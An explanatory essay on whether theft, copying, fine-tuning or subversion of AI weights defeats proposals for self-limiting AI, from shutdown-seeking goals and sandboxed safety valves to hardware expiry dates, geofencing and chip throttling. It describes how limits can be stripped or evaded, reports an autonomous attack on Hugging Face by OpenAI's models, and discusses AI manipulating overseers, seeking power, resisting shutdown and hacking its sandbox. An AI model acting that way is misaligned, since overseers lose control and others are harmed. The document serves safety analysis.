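# Does the risk of theft or hacking undermine proposals for self-limiting AI?

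## What a self-limiting AI is and what an attacker could do to it

A self-limiting AI has restrictions built into its goals, its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the hardware it runs on. Various proposals would have the AI stop working on a set date, run only on licensed machines or in permitted places, or seek its own shutdown. The attraction is that such restrictions keep working when nobody is supervising the AI. The main objection, from computer security, is that a thief could copy or alter the AI, remove the restriction and use the rest. Critics say nobody has demonstrated a device that can withstand a determined attacker who has physical possession of it.

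### Weights, copies and later changes

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of connected simple units that loosely resemble brain cells. The strength of each connection is called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, and the final weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

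Producing weights is very expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage of training that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Once the weights exist, they are cheap to use, with the research organisation RAND (2024) estimating a computing cost of under half a cent for roughly 750 words of text. A thief would also need the model's architecture (the plan of the network), but RAND considers that harder to protect than the weights, because an engineer can memorise it and an attacker may be able to infer it from the weights.

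The weights are also a file. A copy works as well as the original, and copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. Weingart wrote in *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems*, a survey from 2000, that "If information can be seen, it can simply be copied." The largest models take up terabytes, which gives the defender some help because a transfer that big is easier to spot or block. But nobody can recall a copy once it is out. When Meta gave academic researchers access to a powerful language model in 2023, the weights leaked within a week. Some developers deliberately publish weights for anyone to download, and models released this way are called open-weight models.

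A model's weights can still be changed after training. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, and it can add or remove behaviour at a small fraction of the original cost. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples. Developers use fine-tuning to make a model helpful and to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Someone else with the weights can use it to undo the refusals.

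### Where a limit can lie

Many restrictions on current AI are outside the model. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests. Filters screen the requests and the model's responses, and a person may have to approve important actions. A sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, can keep the AI from posting to the internet or changing files. Someone who steals the weights gets the model without these restrictions.

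A limit here is a built-in restriction on what an AI does, where or how long it runs, or how capable it may become. Such limits are easy to combine with external safeguards. In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Turchin (2021) models a defence for AI on the layered safety systems of nuclear power plants, with fail-safe design and capped abilities in the AI itself, isolation around it, and a last-resort way to stop an AI that has escaped.

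A built-in limit can be part of the AI's goals, as when an AI aims at its own shutdown or has no interest in running past a certain date. A limit can also lie more directly in the weights, for example when a model lacks a dangerous ability because the developer kept the relevant material out of its training data. The two kinds overlap, because a neural network's goals are also stored in its weights, and anyone who can retrain the weights may be able to change the goals too. The distinction is still useful because a change in the AI's goals removes the first kind of limit but doesn't give a model knowledge of chemistry it never learned.

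The last place to put the limit is the hardware, which checks a licence, a location or a date before it will run the model. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) sketches a "mortal AI" of this kind, a program with an expiry date after which the hardware, using a trusted clock, will not run it. The paper calls for "provably compliant" hardware, which engineers have mathematically proved to act only as a formal specification allows.

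Suppose a developer builds a capable model to stop working after a year, and somebody copies its weights after two months. If the limit is in the model's goals or weights, the copy has it too, and the thief gets ten months of use unless they retrain the model. If the limit is a clock in the developer's machines, the copy doesn't include it, and the thief may face no limit. The developer could tie the model to hardware by encrypting the weights so that only approved chips can read them. Tegmark and Omohundro propose requiring every maker of powerful chips to build in the same checks. In both cases, the thief would have to defeat a piece of hardware rather than alter a file.

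### Theft and subversion

The holder of an AI is whoever controls a running copy of it. At first that is the developer, and later it may be a customer or a thief. Theft means that a copy leaves the developer's control and gets a new holder, as when someone copies the one-year model in month two. Subversion means that someone alters or misdirects the AI in place, for example by breaking into the developer's servers to delete the expiry date or by making the clock report the wrong year.

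Discussions of AI security often focus on either theft or tampering. RAND's 2024 study covers the theft, copying and mimicry of weights, and explicitly excludes attacks on a model's integrity (whether anyone has altered it) and availability (whether it runs when its owner needs it). RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide for organisations that deploy AI, however, discusses stolen and altered weights together and lists copied models, degraded performance and targeted attacks among the results.

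Theft and subversion call for different defences. An alarm triggered by terabytes leaving the network won't detect a small edit to a file. An owner who discovers subversion can restore the model from a clean copy, but that doesn't help against theft. However, a thief has to find machines to run the model on, while a subverted AI still runs on the owner's machines, serves the owner's customers and has the owner's permissions.

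An attacker can subvert an AI without touching its weights. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the AI reads while working. According to Bengio and colleagues, the success rates that developers report for such attacks fell between May 2024 and August 2025 but remained fairly high. An attacker may also want to trigger a limit early, to disable an AI that other people depend on. Tegmark and Omohundro admit that hardware that disables itself when someone tampers with it gives an enemy a way to knock the system out.

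Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, fits neither category well. It copies abilities without taking the weights. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accuse China-based companies of distilling leading American models. The new model may not inherit the original's limit. If someone distils the one-year model in month two, the new model learns from the answers of a model that still works fully, and there is no obvious reason why it should pick up the expiry date.

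### Four kinds of attacker

A remote intruder breaks in over a network without touching the machine. The intruder may be an AI. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected an autonomous attack on its systems, and days later OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried it out (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*).

An insider, such as an employee, a contractor or the engineer who replaces the batteries, already has access and can do damage for many years. In *Tamper Resistance* (2020), the security engineer Ross Anderson recalls the Walker family, who sold the US Navy's cryptographic keys to the Russians for more than 20 years.

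The owner of a device that contains the AI has physical access to it, and has the time and tools to open, probe or modify it. This attacker may not have broken any law. Anderson notes that in the struggle over printer cartridges, the printer makers and the rivals trying to break their controls were both acting lawfully. Pay-TV companies spent years fighting people who cloned subscriber cards, and phone makers contend with customers who want to unlock their phones. If a model shipped inside robots or ran in customers' own data centres, every customer would likewise be a possible attacker.

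A state service, such as an intelligence agency, has the money, specialists and patience to use all the other routes: hacking the network, recruiting an employee and buying the device. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (December 2026), Mehta reported security assessments that found both companies insufficiently protected against sophisticated government-backed hackers.

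The kind of attacker matters to the one-year model because each kind gets access to different parts of the system. A remote intruder who steals the weights can leave a hardware clock behind, but must then get past any encryption that ties the weights to approved chips. A device owner has physical possession of the clock and the chip as well as the weights.

### Tamper resistance and threat models

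Engineers have worked for decades on protecting machines from the people around them. A tamper-resistant device is hard to open or alter. Weingart compares tamper resistance to a bank vault and gives the example of a cash machine, whose thick steel and weight make it hard to steal, although thieves have done so with towing chains and four-wheel-drive vehicles. A tamper-evident device shows afterwards that someone has opened or altered it, for example with white paint that bleeds red when scratched. Tamper evidence does not prevent an attack, and it is useful only if someone inspects the device, which is a problem if the attacker owns it.

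Some devices also erase their secret keys automatically when they sense tampering, which is called zeroisation. The *zeroization* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, requires that nobody can recover any information about the key's value afterwards. The idea is older than computers. Navies weighted their codebooks so that sailors could throw them overboard before capture, and some mechanical cipher machines lost their key settings when anyone opened the case. For an AI, the machine would store the model's weights in encrypted form and erase the key when someone breaks in, leaving the thief with a useless file. The trigger is hard to set. Aircraft holds can get as cold as −40°C, and a device that erases itself when frozen may not survive delivery. Anderson's group bought security modules on eBay that no longer worked when they arrived.

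A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a chip meant to keep data and programs secret even from the machine's owner. iPhones use one to store fingerprints and keys. Enclaves on larger processors might make it possible to run a program on someone else's computer without that person being able to read it. A developer would need roughly this to give a customer a limited AI.

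None of these techniques makes a device completely secure. Smith (2011), in *Tamper Evidence*, writes that the engineers who build such devices tend to treat "tamper-proof" as an aspiration, even when the devices are marketed that way. A claim of security makes sense only relative to a threat model, which is a statement of who the attacker is, what access and resources they have, and what counts as their success. Anderson, in *Monitoring Systems*, treats the attacker's likely skill, equipment and determination as an important consideration in designing any alarm. In 1991, IBM similarly sorted attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations. An ordinary microcontroller is designed to stop only the clever outsider, while IBM's later 4758 security processor was designed to stop a funded organisation. RAND likewise defines each of its five security levels for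 model weights by the strongest attacker that level should stop.

Threat models also go out of date. Anderson observes that clever outsiders can now rent equipment that once only funded organisations had, and Weingart says that engineers must periodically repeat any evaluation of physical security. This makes it harder to limit an AI permanently, because a thief can keep an encrypted copy and wait for better tools.

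The attacker's goal matters just as much. If the thief who copied the one-year model wants to run it in month thirteen, success depends on how hard the expiry date is to remove. If the thief wants to do something terrible in month three, even an unbreakable expiry date wouldn't prevent it. And if the developer's worry was that its own model might still be running, forgotten or out of control, years after anyone had checked it, the limit on the developer's copy still protects against that after the theft.

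To say that theft or hacking undermines self-limiting AI could mean that the limit becomes worthless, because anyone dangerous enough to matter will remove it. It could also mean that the limit protects against fewer dangers than its designers hoped, perhaps against accidents and careless owners but not against a capable thief.

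## Proposals that build the limit into the AI or its hardware

How much a thief can undo depends on where the designers put the limit and what they were worried about. Designers who put it in the AI's goals mostly fear an AI that resists its developers, and they assume those developers still have the AI in their possession. Tegmark and Omohundro, who put it in the hardware, also considered leaked and stolen models.

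### An AI that aims at its own shutdown

An AI with a long-term goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. It also has a reason to acquire computing power and money, which help with almost any goal. Researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes to avoid it by making shutdown the AI's only final goal. Such an AI would press its off-button if it could reach it.

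An AI whose only goal is to shut itself down would do no work if it could shut down immediately. The second half of the proposal is therefore an "unfriendly environment", which keeps the AI from shutting down until it has done its work or developed a dangerous ability. If developers fear that the AI will learn to hack, for example, they can lock the shutdown button in a safe that opens to anyone who can crack its cryptographic codes, and offer the AI access in exchange for completed tasks. As long as the AI can't hack, doing the tasks is its best route to shutdown. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and switches itself off. For an AI that should stay offline, the developers could put the shutdown instructions on a website, so that it would shut down if it got online.

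Goldstein and Robinson think developers could train an AI to have the goal of shutting down more easily than most other goals. Shutdown is simple to define, for instance as the AI's use of computing power falling below a threshold, while a goal like human flourishing is very hard to define. Developers could put a shutdown button in the training environment and give the AI a large reward for pressing it. But the AI might come to value pressing the button rather than shutting down, which would give it a reason to disconnect the button and keep pressing it.

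Shutdown also has an advantage over other modest-looking goals. An AI with the goal of making at least a thousand paperclips can never be quite certain that it has made them, so it has a reason to keep counting and producing, using more and more resources. An AI with the goal of shutting down can't do anything further once it succeeds, and it can't wrongly believe that it has succeeded, because any AI that is still thinking can tell that it is still running.

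The best-known objection comes from Soares and colleagues, who argued in 2015 that such an AI would manipulate people into switching it off. Goldstein and Robinson reply that developers could make misbehaviour a poor strategy. One option is a "slow shutdown", which leaves the AI running but with too little computing power to manipulate anyone. They add that if an attempt fails, the AI will be off, so the developers can fix the environment and try again. That seems right for an AI that does only minor harm. It is less reassuring for one that could do serious harm before it is shut down, and Goldstein and Robinson are open to the possibility that nobody can build a good enough environment for a superintelligent AI.

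Goldstein and Robinson don't discuss theft. In their design, the shutdown goal is in the weights, but the safe, the website and the bargain belong to the developer, so a thief who copies the weights gets the goal without the barriers. If the thief's machine offers an easy way to shut down, the copy may switch itself off, and the thief gains little. But the thief can also offer the developer's bargain, promising to shut the AI down once it finishes a task, and nothing in the goal makes the AI prefer the developer's offer to the thief's. The thief doesn't need to add a safe that opens when the AI learns to hack. The thief could also try to train the goal away. Goldstein and Robinson note that the AI may resist this, but whether any trained-in safeguard can survive retraining is a separate problem.

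They come closest to considering a hostile holder when they discuss what they call the safety tax. If the strategy makes AI less useful, some firms will have an incentive to skip it, and they concede that even a few bad actors could create serious risks. They suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs to test the development process, then giving other goals to the AIs that customers use. They acknowledge that the deployed AIs would then lose the automatic shutdown. A thief who took one of those would have an AI without that limit.

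### A safety valve for unexpected abilities

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) uses the shutdown goal as a failsafe that developers can add to other safety methods. The AI's primary goal is to shut itself down, and its secondary goal is to do something useful if it can't. A weak AI does the useful work because it can't shut itself down, but an AI much more capable than its developers expected succeeds in doing so, just as a safety valve opens when the pressure gets too high.

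The AI runs inside two sandboxes, one within the other. The developers make the inner one weak on purpose, so that an AI with any ability that would worry them can get out. A simple and fast shutdown button sits between the two sandboxes. The developers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can. If they worry that the AI might gain free access to the web, they can set up a public website and tell the AI that a single visit to it opens the inner sandbox. If they worry about manipulation, they can provide puzzles that test how well the AI understands other minds. The puzzles have to be easier than manipulating a real person, or the AI may manipulate someone first.

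Other safety designs use tripwires, which monitor an AI for dangerous behaviour, but a clever AI might learn to avoid them. In this design, the AI has a reason to set off the tripwire. The goal has to be worded carefully, though. If the goal is only to press the button, the AI may find a way to press it without shutting down, and then acquire resources to make sure it really has pressed it. If the goal is to shut down by any means, the AI may choose a terrible one, such as blowing up the world, which is Conitzer's example. Conitzer suggests combining the two goals, so that the AI aims to shut itself down by pressing the button.

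Conitzer also sets out what would have to be true for the valve to guarantee safety. The argument describes each AI by a list of scores, one for each ability, called a capabilities vector. One AI is strictly below another if it scores lower on every ability. The assumption is that for every dangerous vector *c* there is a strictly lower vector *a* that meets four conditions:

- (a) An AI with the abilities in *a*, or any greater abilities, can break out of the inner sandbox.
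- (b) The developers will at some point try an AI with a vector *b* between *a* and *c*, and will finish evaluating it before they try anything stronger.
- (c) That AI will immediately break out and press the button.
- (d) The developers will then immediately stop creating stronger AI.

The informal theorem is that, under this assumption, the developers never create an AI with dangerous abilities. Suppose an AI becomes dangerous when it scores 8 for hacking and 6 for persuasion, but needs only 5 and 4 to get out of the inner sandbox. Before reaching the dangerous scores, the developers test an AI that scores 6 and 5. It gets out and presses the button that shuts it down, and the developers stop before building the dangerous one. The proof is by contradiction. If the dangerous AI existed, the developers would already have tested a weaker one, seen it shut down and stopped.

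The logic is sound, but its four conditions, which Conitzer calls rather strong, are hard to meet. The first requires the developers to anticipate every dangerous ability. The second fails if abilities jump suddenly. The third fails if training has produced an AI that only appears to have the right goal, or one that delays its shutdown to finish the useful work first.

The fourth condition depends on people, and Conitzer worries that developers may set the bar for escape too high or decide not to use the valve at all. After a shutdown, they may switch the AI back on and strengthen the inner sandbox to get more work out of it. Competing developers could do this repeatedly, each accepting slightly more risk than the last. A developer who does this is a holder removing a limit, with full access to the system and every legal right to change it. If Conitzer is right to take this seriously, a limit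 that depends on the holder's cooperation is vulnerable even without theft.

Conitzer never mentions theft, but if all four conditions of the theorem hold, there is no dangerous AI to steal. A thief could still take the AI with scores of 6 and 5, or an earlier one, and train it further. Condition (d) covers this only if "the developers" includes everyone who has a copy. The valve would also be unlikely to work on a stolen copy. The sandboxes and the button are part of the developer's setup, and if the developer states the two goals in written instructions, the thief can leave those out without retraining the AI.

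### An AI with nothing to gain from power

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes an AI designed to have no use for power in the outside world. The design is based on reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns to choose the actions that earn it the most reward. If sufficiently capable, such an AI might find that the surest way to earn reward is to take control of the system that provides it and disable anyone who might interfere.

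A design called BoMAI (for "boxed myopic artificial intelligence") divides the AI's life into episodes, and the AI tries to earn reward only in the current episode. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages, types replies and gives the rewards. The episode ends before the door can open, and any remaining steps earn a reward of zero. The AI can influence the outside world only through the operator, and only after the operator has left. By then it has received all the reward it was trying to earn, so seizing power outside would not increase that reward.

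This argument works only if the AI believes it, and BoMAI has to learn how the world works from experience. It might suspect that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds. It could then try to trick the operator into starting a process outside that later alters the memory. To rule this out, Cohen and colleagues build in a bias against theories of the world that need a lot of memory during an episode. A theory that uses ℓ memory cells starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is one half, each extra cell halves that weight. They expect a theory that includes changes in the outside world during an episode to need more memory than one in which the outside world is frozen until the door opens.

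Given that expectation, they prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that the AI plans only with harmless theories from some episode onwards approaches 1. They also prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would. Both results are about the long run, and Cohen and colleagues have only informal arguments for the period before that. Their evidence for the memory assumption is a small comparison of game-playing programs, which they call preliminary. BoMAI also needs far too much computation to run, because it has to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later paper on the same design, still describes it as impractical.

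In the proposed design, the operator's room is a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum, and a second concrete box with a metal cage that blocks radio signals. If the pressure rises in either near-vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation, including the operator. Cohen and colleagues say a nation or a large company could afford to build it.

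The barriers are designed to keep information in, although a burglar who drilled through the wall during an episode would trigger them too. But the system disarms the explosives and lets air into the vacuum layers whenever the operator opens the door, so a burglar could wait until then. Theft isn't part of the argument, and the safety proof doesn't cover such a case because it assumes that "the computer running the algorithm has not been tampered with".

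Someone who copied BoMAI and ran it on a networked machine would have the program but not the room. The AI could then affect the outside world while still earning reward, so it would again have a reason to seek power. A commenter on Michael Cohen's *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), the forum post that first presented the design, wondered whether it might be enough for the AI to believe that the box works. A stolen copy might keep that belief for a while, but it would continue learning, and its new surroundings would give it evidence that the belief is false.

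### Locks in the hardware

*We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (Omohundro, 2013) gave an early list of limits that depend on the machine. It proposed that the first autonomous systems should provably run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources, shut down in specified conditions and improve themselves only in ways that preserve these rules. Omohundro also recommended giving the AI goals that favour obeying the constraints, because a proof holds only where its model matches the machine, and an AI motivated to break out would look for mismatches. Researchers had recently shown, for example, that one virtual machine could extract a secret key from a supposedly separate one on the same computer. Giving the AI such goals does not help against a thief, who also has a motive to look for mismatches and whose goals the designer can't choose.

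A decade later, Tegmark and Omohundro described several applications, including the expiry date of their mortal AI. A geofenced AI runs only where the rules allow, and its hardware finds its position with built-in satellite navigation. A throttled AI runs on chips that need a constant supply of digital tokens. A regulator could issue tokens to an approved project, which would pass them on to its machines. If the tokens expire quickly, the issuer also has a kill switch, because every AI that depends on them stops soon after the supply does. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to breeding dangerous bacteria that need a rare chemical, so that they die if they escape from the laboratory.

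These limits are meant to bind anyone who holds the AI. Each program would carry a mathematical proof that it obeys the rules, and provably compliant hardware would check the proof before running the program. A thief who deleted the expiry date would need a proof for the altered program, and no valid proof exists for a program that breaks the rules. Tegmark and Omohundro address theft more directly than the other writers discussed here. They want provable security for the computers that hold powerful AI, so that outsiders can't steal it, and they argue that even someone who downloads an open model could not make it do what the hardware forbids. They want the checks in every powerful chip because malicious users can currently run open models on any machine they can get.

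The physicist Anthony Aguirre introduced the idea of throttling in *Crypto-fed Computation* (2022). A chip designed this way needs a steady stream of cryptographic keys, and without them it slows to a small fraction of its normal speed or stops. Whoever supplies the keys can see how much computing is being done, require a large project to keep renewing its permission, and stop the project.

Suppose a regulator issues expiring tokens, each of which lets one particular chip run for an hour. The chip sends a request with a digital signature that only it can produce. The regulator's computer verifies the request and returns a token with the regulator's signature. A lock inside the chip checks that signature and the expiry time, then lets the processing cores run. Shortly before the hour is up, the chip requests another token. If none arrives, the lock slows or stops the cores. The regulator can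 therefore shut the AI down by withholding new tokens. An AI that had escaped its developers' control couldn't prevent this by cutting the connection, because it would then receive no new tokens.

Aguirre sketches several ways to build the lock:

- In the coin-fed version, a chip pays for each batch of computation from a digital wallet, and someone outside refills it. Aguirre was unsure how to stop a cheat from faking the confirmation that the chip had paid.
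- In another version, the chip and a separate controller exchange signed messages, much as in the example above. The software that handles the messages on the chip would have to be secure against meddling.
- The simplest version stores scrambled fingerprints of a fixed set of keys in the chip. Each key fits one fingerprint, unlocks a set number of operations and works once. The chip therefore has a hard limit on how much it can ever compute.

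These versions ration the amount of computation, and Aguirre notes that a chip might request more permission tokens than it needs and save the surplus for later. Making the tokens expire soon after they are issued would deal with that, but it would require a clock that the holder can't turn back.

The proposal also assumes that getting around the lock is about as hard as remanufacturing the chip, and that the chip's holder has no good alternative. Later designs such as embedded off-switches and FlexHEG have to meet the same standard of difficulty. Aguirre admits that bad actors could use chips without locks unless strong laws forbade them. In reply to a comment, Aguirre expected the lock to be used mainly in large, known computing clusters, as an independent check and a failsafe. There it has a good chance of stopping a runaway AI or a developer who breaks an agreement, because the machines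 are already in place, but a thief who copies the weights to another cluster avoids it.

Attackers could also target the supply of tokens. They could steal the issuer's secret keys to keep locked chips running, or block the supply to stop every AI that relied on it. The issuer would need at least as much protection as the weights.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Aguirre called the token scheme embryonic in 2022, and in 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro listed mortal, geofenced and throttled AI as ideas for researchers to flesh out. But some of the parts are ordinary products. Apple and Intel have sold processors with secure enclaves, which can hold the keys that such a scheme needs. Aguirre had also heard that manufacturers sell some graphics chips in two versions with identical hardware, limiting the speed of one for commercial reasons.

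Lawmakers have come closer to requiring location tracking than any of the other mechanisms. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, is meant to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the draft would allow tracking through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips.

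The industry has given mixed accounts of whether this is possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which the chipmaker Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had responded in private technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster said they had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. This gives some reason to think location signals are feasible, but the evidence is one politician's recollection.

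The bill is also weaker than a geofence. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. It gives the government up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism for exported chips. As far as practicable, the mechanism must enable "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. Periodic inspections would count, and the Commerce Department would choose among the options. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that a company expecting an inspection could move incriminating equipment beforehand. The quoted requirement is only to detect diversion. Even a chip that reliably reports its location would not do what Tegmark and Omohundro's geofence does, because it could report that it is in the wrong country and keep computing.

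The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), a news summary based on Bloomberg's reporting, listed the Chip Security Act in the House's defence bill and reported that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days. If the one-year deadline from March survives, the requirement might not take effect until late 2027.

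Location checks would make it harder for a thief abroad to assemble a large cluster of smuggled chips, but they would not stop the thief from running a stolen model on chips they already own lawfully. The table below compares what happens under each proposal if someone copies the model to ordinary hardware, meaning machines without special locks. It assumes the developer has not encrypted the weights for approved chips.

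| Proposal | Place of the limit | Danger it addresses | If someone copies the weights to ordinary hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown-seeking AI | The AI's goals, plus barriers that the developer sets up | An AI that resists shutdown or gains dangerous abilities | The goal goes with the copy until someone trains it away; the barriers stay behind |
| Shutdown safety valve | The AI's goals, plus two sandboxes and a button | An AI more capable than its developers expected | The sandboxes and button stay behind; the goal does too if it was only in written instructions |
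| Unambitious AGI (BoMAI) | The AI's short-term goal, plus a sealed room | An AI that seeks power to secure its reward | The program still pursues reward within each episode, but power outside the room can now help it |
| Mortal AI | A clock and checks in the hardware | An AI that runs past its approved date | The expiry date has no effect |
| Geofenced AI | A location module and checks in the hardware | Spread to forbidden places, and misuse there | The copy runs anywhere |
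| Throttled AI and kill switch | A lock in the chip, plus an outside supply of tokens | Unapproved large-scale computing, or an AI out of control | The copy needs no tokens; the issuer can still stop the original |
| Chip location verification | Signals from exported chips, or inspections and company statements | Chip smuggling | Nothing changes, because the check applies to the chip and not to the model |

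## The view that a limit a thief can remove gives no safety

Most of these limits stop working, at least in part, once somebody copies the model to an ordinary machine. The most pessimistic conclusion is that they are worthless, and the argument for it has four premises:

1. An attacker with enough resources can open any device.
2. A capable AI will attract attackers with those resources.
3. These attackers can remove the limit and keep the AI's abilities.
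4. An unlimited copy is as dangerous as an AI that never had a limit.

Therefore, the limit gives no safety.

### Why someone might accept the premises

The claim about devices starts from the attacker's advantages. Someone who holds a device can study it for years after engineers have fixed its design, and can buy more of the same model to practise on. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, observes that economic pressure and strategic interests often put powerful chips in places with little oversight. Petrie also warns that a sophisticated physical attack could defeat locks that rely on firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, by targeting a single point of failure. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls for more research on protecting the components of such locks against tampering.

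The claim that capable AI attracts strong attackers is hard to dispute for the best models, since stealing one spares the thief the cost of developing it. The abilities that make a limit seem necessary also make the model more valuable to a thief, so the strongest attackers go after the models whose limits matter most. For example, if a developer gives a model an expiry date because it can break into well-defended computers, an intelligence service will want the model for the same reason.

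If the restriction is in the hardware and the weights are unencrypted, the thief only needs to run the model on a machine without the restriction. Such machines will be around for a long time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls hardware development times a central unresolved constraint, because new AI chips take years to design and make, and even longer to displace the old ones. If the restriction is in the weights, the thief can try to train it away. Only one thief has to succeed, because that thief can sell or publish the modified weights, and others can then use them without having the thief's skill.

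Once a thief has removed a model's expiry date, the copy can do as much harm as a model that never had one. Its holder may even be more likely to misuse it, since they were willing to steal it.

### Braun's argument about stolen models

Dan Braun, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside neural networks), made a related argument on the forum LessWrong. Braun's example was AI control, a field that looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to subvert its developers. A model that could do much damage this way would probably be very capable in general. The institutions with the best hackers would therefore go to great lengths to steal it, or to steal enough of the ideas behind it to build their own. Braun thought that current developers were not on track to stop them in the coming years. Since a developer's precautions do nothing about a thief's copy, Braun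 concluded that the field would help in the coming years only under one or more of these conditions:

- Models that scheme against their developers are not capable or dangerous enough to be a top target.
- Only developers who can defeat the best hackers build such models, which rules out today's companies for at least several years.
- The work is of no direct use yet, but it advances the field for a time when developers have better security.
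- The stolen model does serious harm, but the total is still lower than if the developer's own copy had escaped as well. Braun considered this much weaker for models that could threaten humanity's existence.
- The thieves take strong enough precautions themselves and don't misuse the AI.

Part of the last condition, that thieves will take precautions, is more plausible than it may look, because they don't want to lose control of the AI either. One commenter suggested publishing safety methods so that thieves would use them. Braun hoped that thieves would take precautions but did not want to rely on it. The other part, that they won't misuse the AI, depends on who they are.

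Commenters pointed out that the reasoning applies to any safety method that is costly or difficult to operate, and Braun agreed. Another commenter thought it applied equally to alignment, the attempt to give an AI the goals its developers intend. The theft of an aligned AI might lead to a war fought with AI, or competition might push the original developer to build stronger models that were less likely to be aligned. If the risk of theft makes control work pointless, it seems to make most other safety work pointless too.

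That is a reason to doubt the strong conclusion, though it doesn't refute it. The more modest lesson is that almost every safety method depends on security. One commenter thought security might well be both more important than technical safety work done in advance and harder to make progress on. Commenters also disputed that precautions lose all their value after a theft, as do defenders of imperfect limits.

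Braun's argument applies most directly to barriers that stay with the developer, such as Goldstein and Robinson's locked safe or the sealed room for BoMAI. A built-in limit is supposed to avoid the problem because it stays with the stolen copy. To extend the argument to such limits, a critic must also show that the thief can remove them, which is the third premise.

### Three meanings of "impossible"

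Critics who say a secure device is impossible may mean that nobody has proved any device secure, that attackers have broken the devices tested so far, or that no device can ever be secure. These claims need different evidence. The third is the strongest, and the premise that an attacker with enough resources can open any device is a version of it.

A device can be secure before anyone is able to prove it, just as a theorem can be true for centuries before anyone proves it. Tegmark and Omohundro, however, argue that a missing proof implies a weakness. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in all models has a proof. Since even the largest computers have a finite number of states, they infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. At most, this shows that a device is breakable when no proof exists, not when a proof simply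 hasn't been found yet.

A record of broken devices is better evidence for the pessimist, but it supports a prediction that new devices will be broken, not a claim that secure ones are impossible. The strength of that prediction depends on which devices people attacked, how much they spent and what they got out. If students with cheap equipment repeatedly open ordinary chips, a well-funded attacker can probably open them too. The same record is much weaker evidence about a new design that costs a hundred times as much to attack.

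A critic would need a general argument, perhaps from physics, to show that no device can ever be secure. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an adversary who uses enough energy can probably destroy any hardware. But destroying a device is different from opening it, because a thief left with a melted chip has neither the key nor the model.

The pessimist only has to show that the attackers who want a particular AI can open the devices its developer uses. This is more plausible than the claim that no device can keep attackers out, but it has to be checked case by case, and it may stop being true when the devices improve.

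### From some attacker to any attacker

Even if someone with enough resources can break any device, it doesn't follow that every attacker can, because some may lack those resources. People easily confuse the two claims because "it can be broken" could mean either.

Suppose that removing a limit costs $50 million in equipment and expert time. A large state can afford that, but a criminal gang probably can't. So the limit gives no lasting protection against the state, but it may give a lot against the gang.

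The pessimist's best reply is that if the state ends up with an unlimited file and someone leaks it, the gang gets the AI for nothing. Whether the state's $50 million attack makes that possible depends on how the locks work. If opening one chip reveals a key that decrypts the weights, the attacker pays once and anyone who gets the decrypted file can use it. If each chip has its own lock and the thief has to open them one at a time, the cost grows with the number of chips. At $20,000 a chip, using a thousand would cost $20 million. A leaked file would not spare the gang that cost, although the gang could still look for chips without locks.

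The argument's conclusion also doesn't follow from its premises, which are about what attackers can do, not what they will do. If the chance of theft is small, the limit still has some value. The conclusion also depends on the stolen copy being the only danger that counts. Defenders of limits reject this because the developer's own copy may be dangerous too.

The four premises therefore depend on different kinds of evidence:

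| Premise | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker with enough resources can open any device | Successful attacks on the best-protected devices | A device that survives years of well-funded attacks, or a proof that covers physical attack |
| A capable AI will attract such attackers | Thefts and attempted thefts of weights | Signs that strong attackers prefer to build, distil or download their own models |
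| They can remove the limit and keep the abilities | Experiments in which cheap fine-tuning strips out a trained-in limit | Limits that cost about as much to remove as a new model costs to train, or encryption that lets a model run without revealing its weights |
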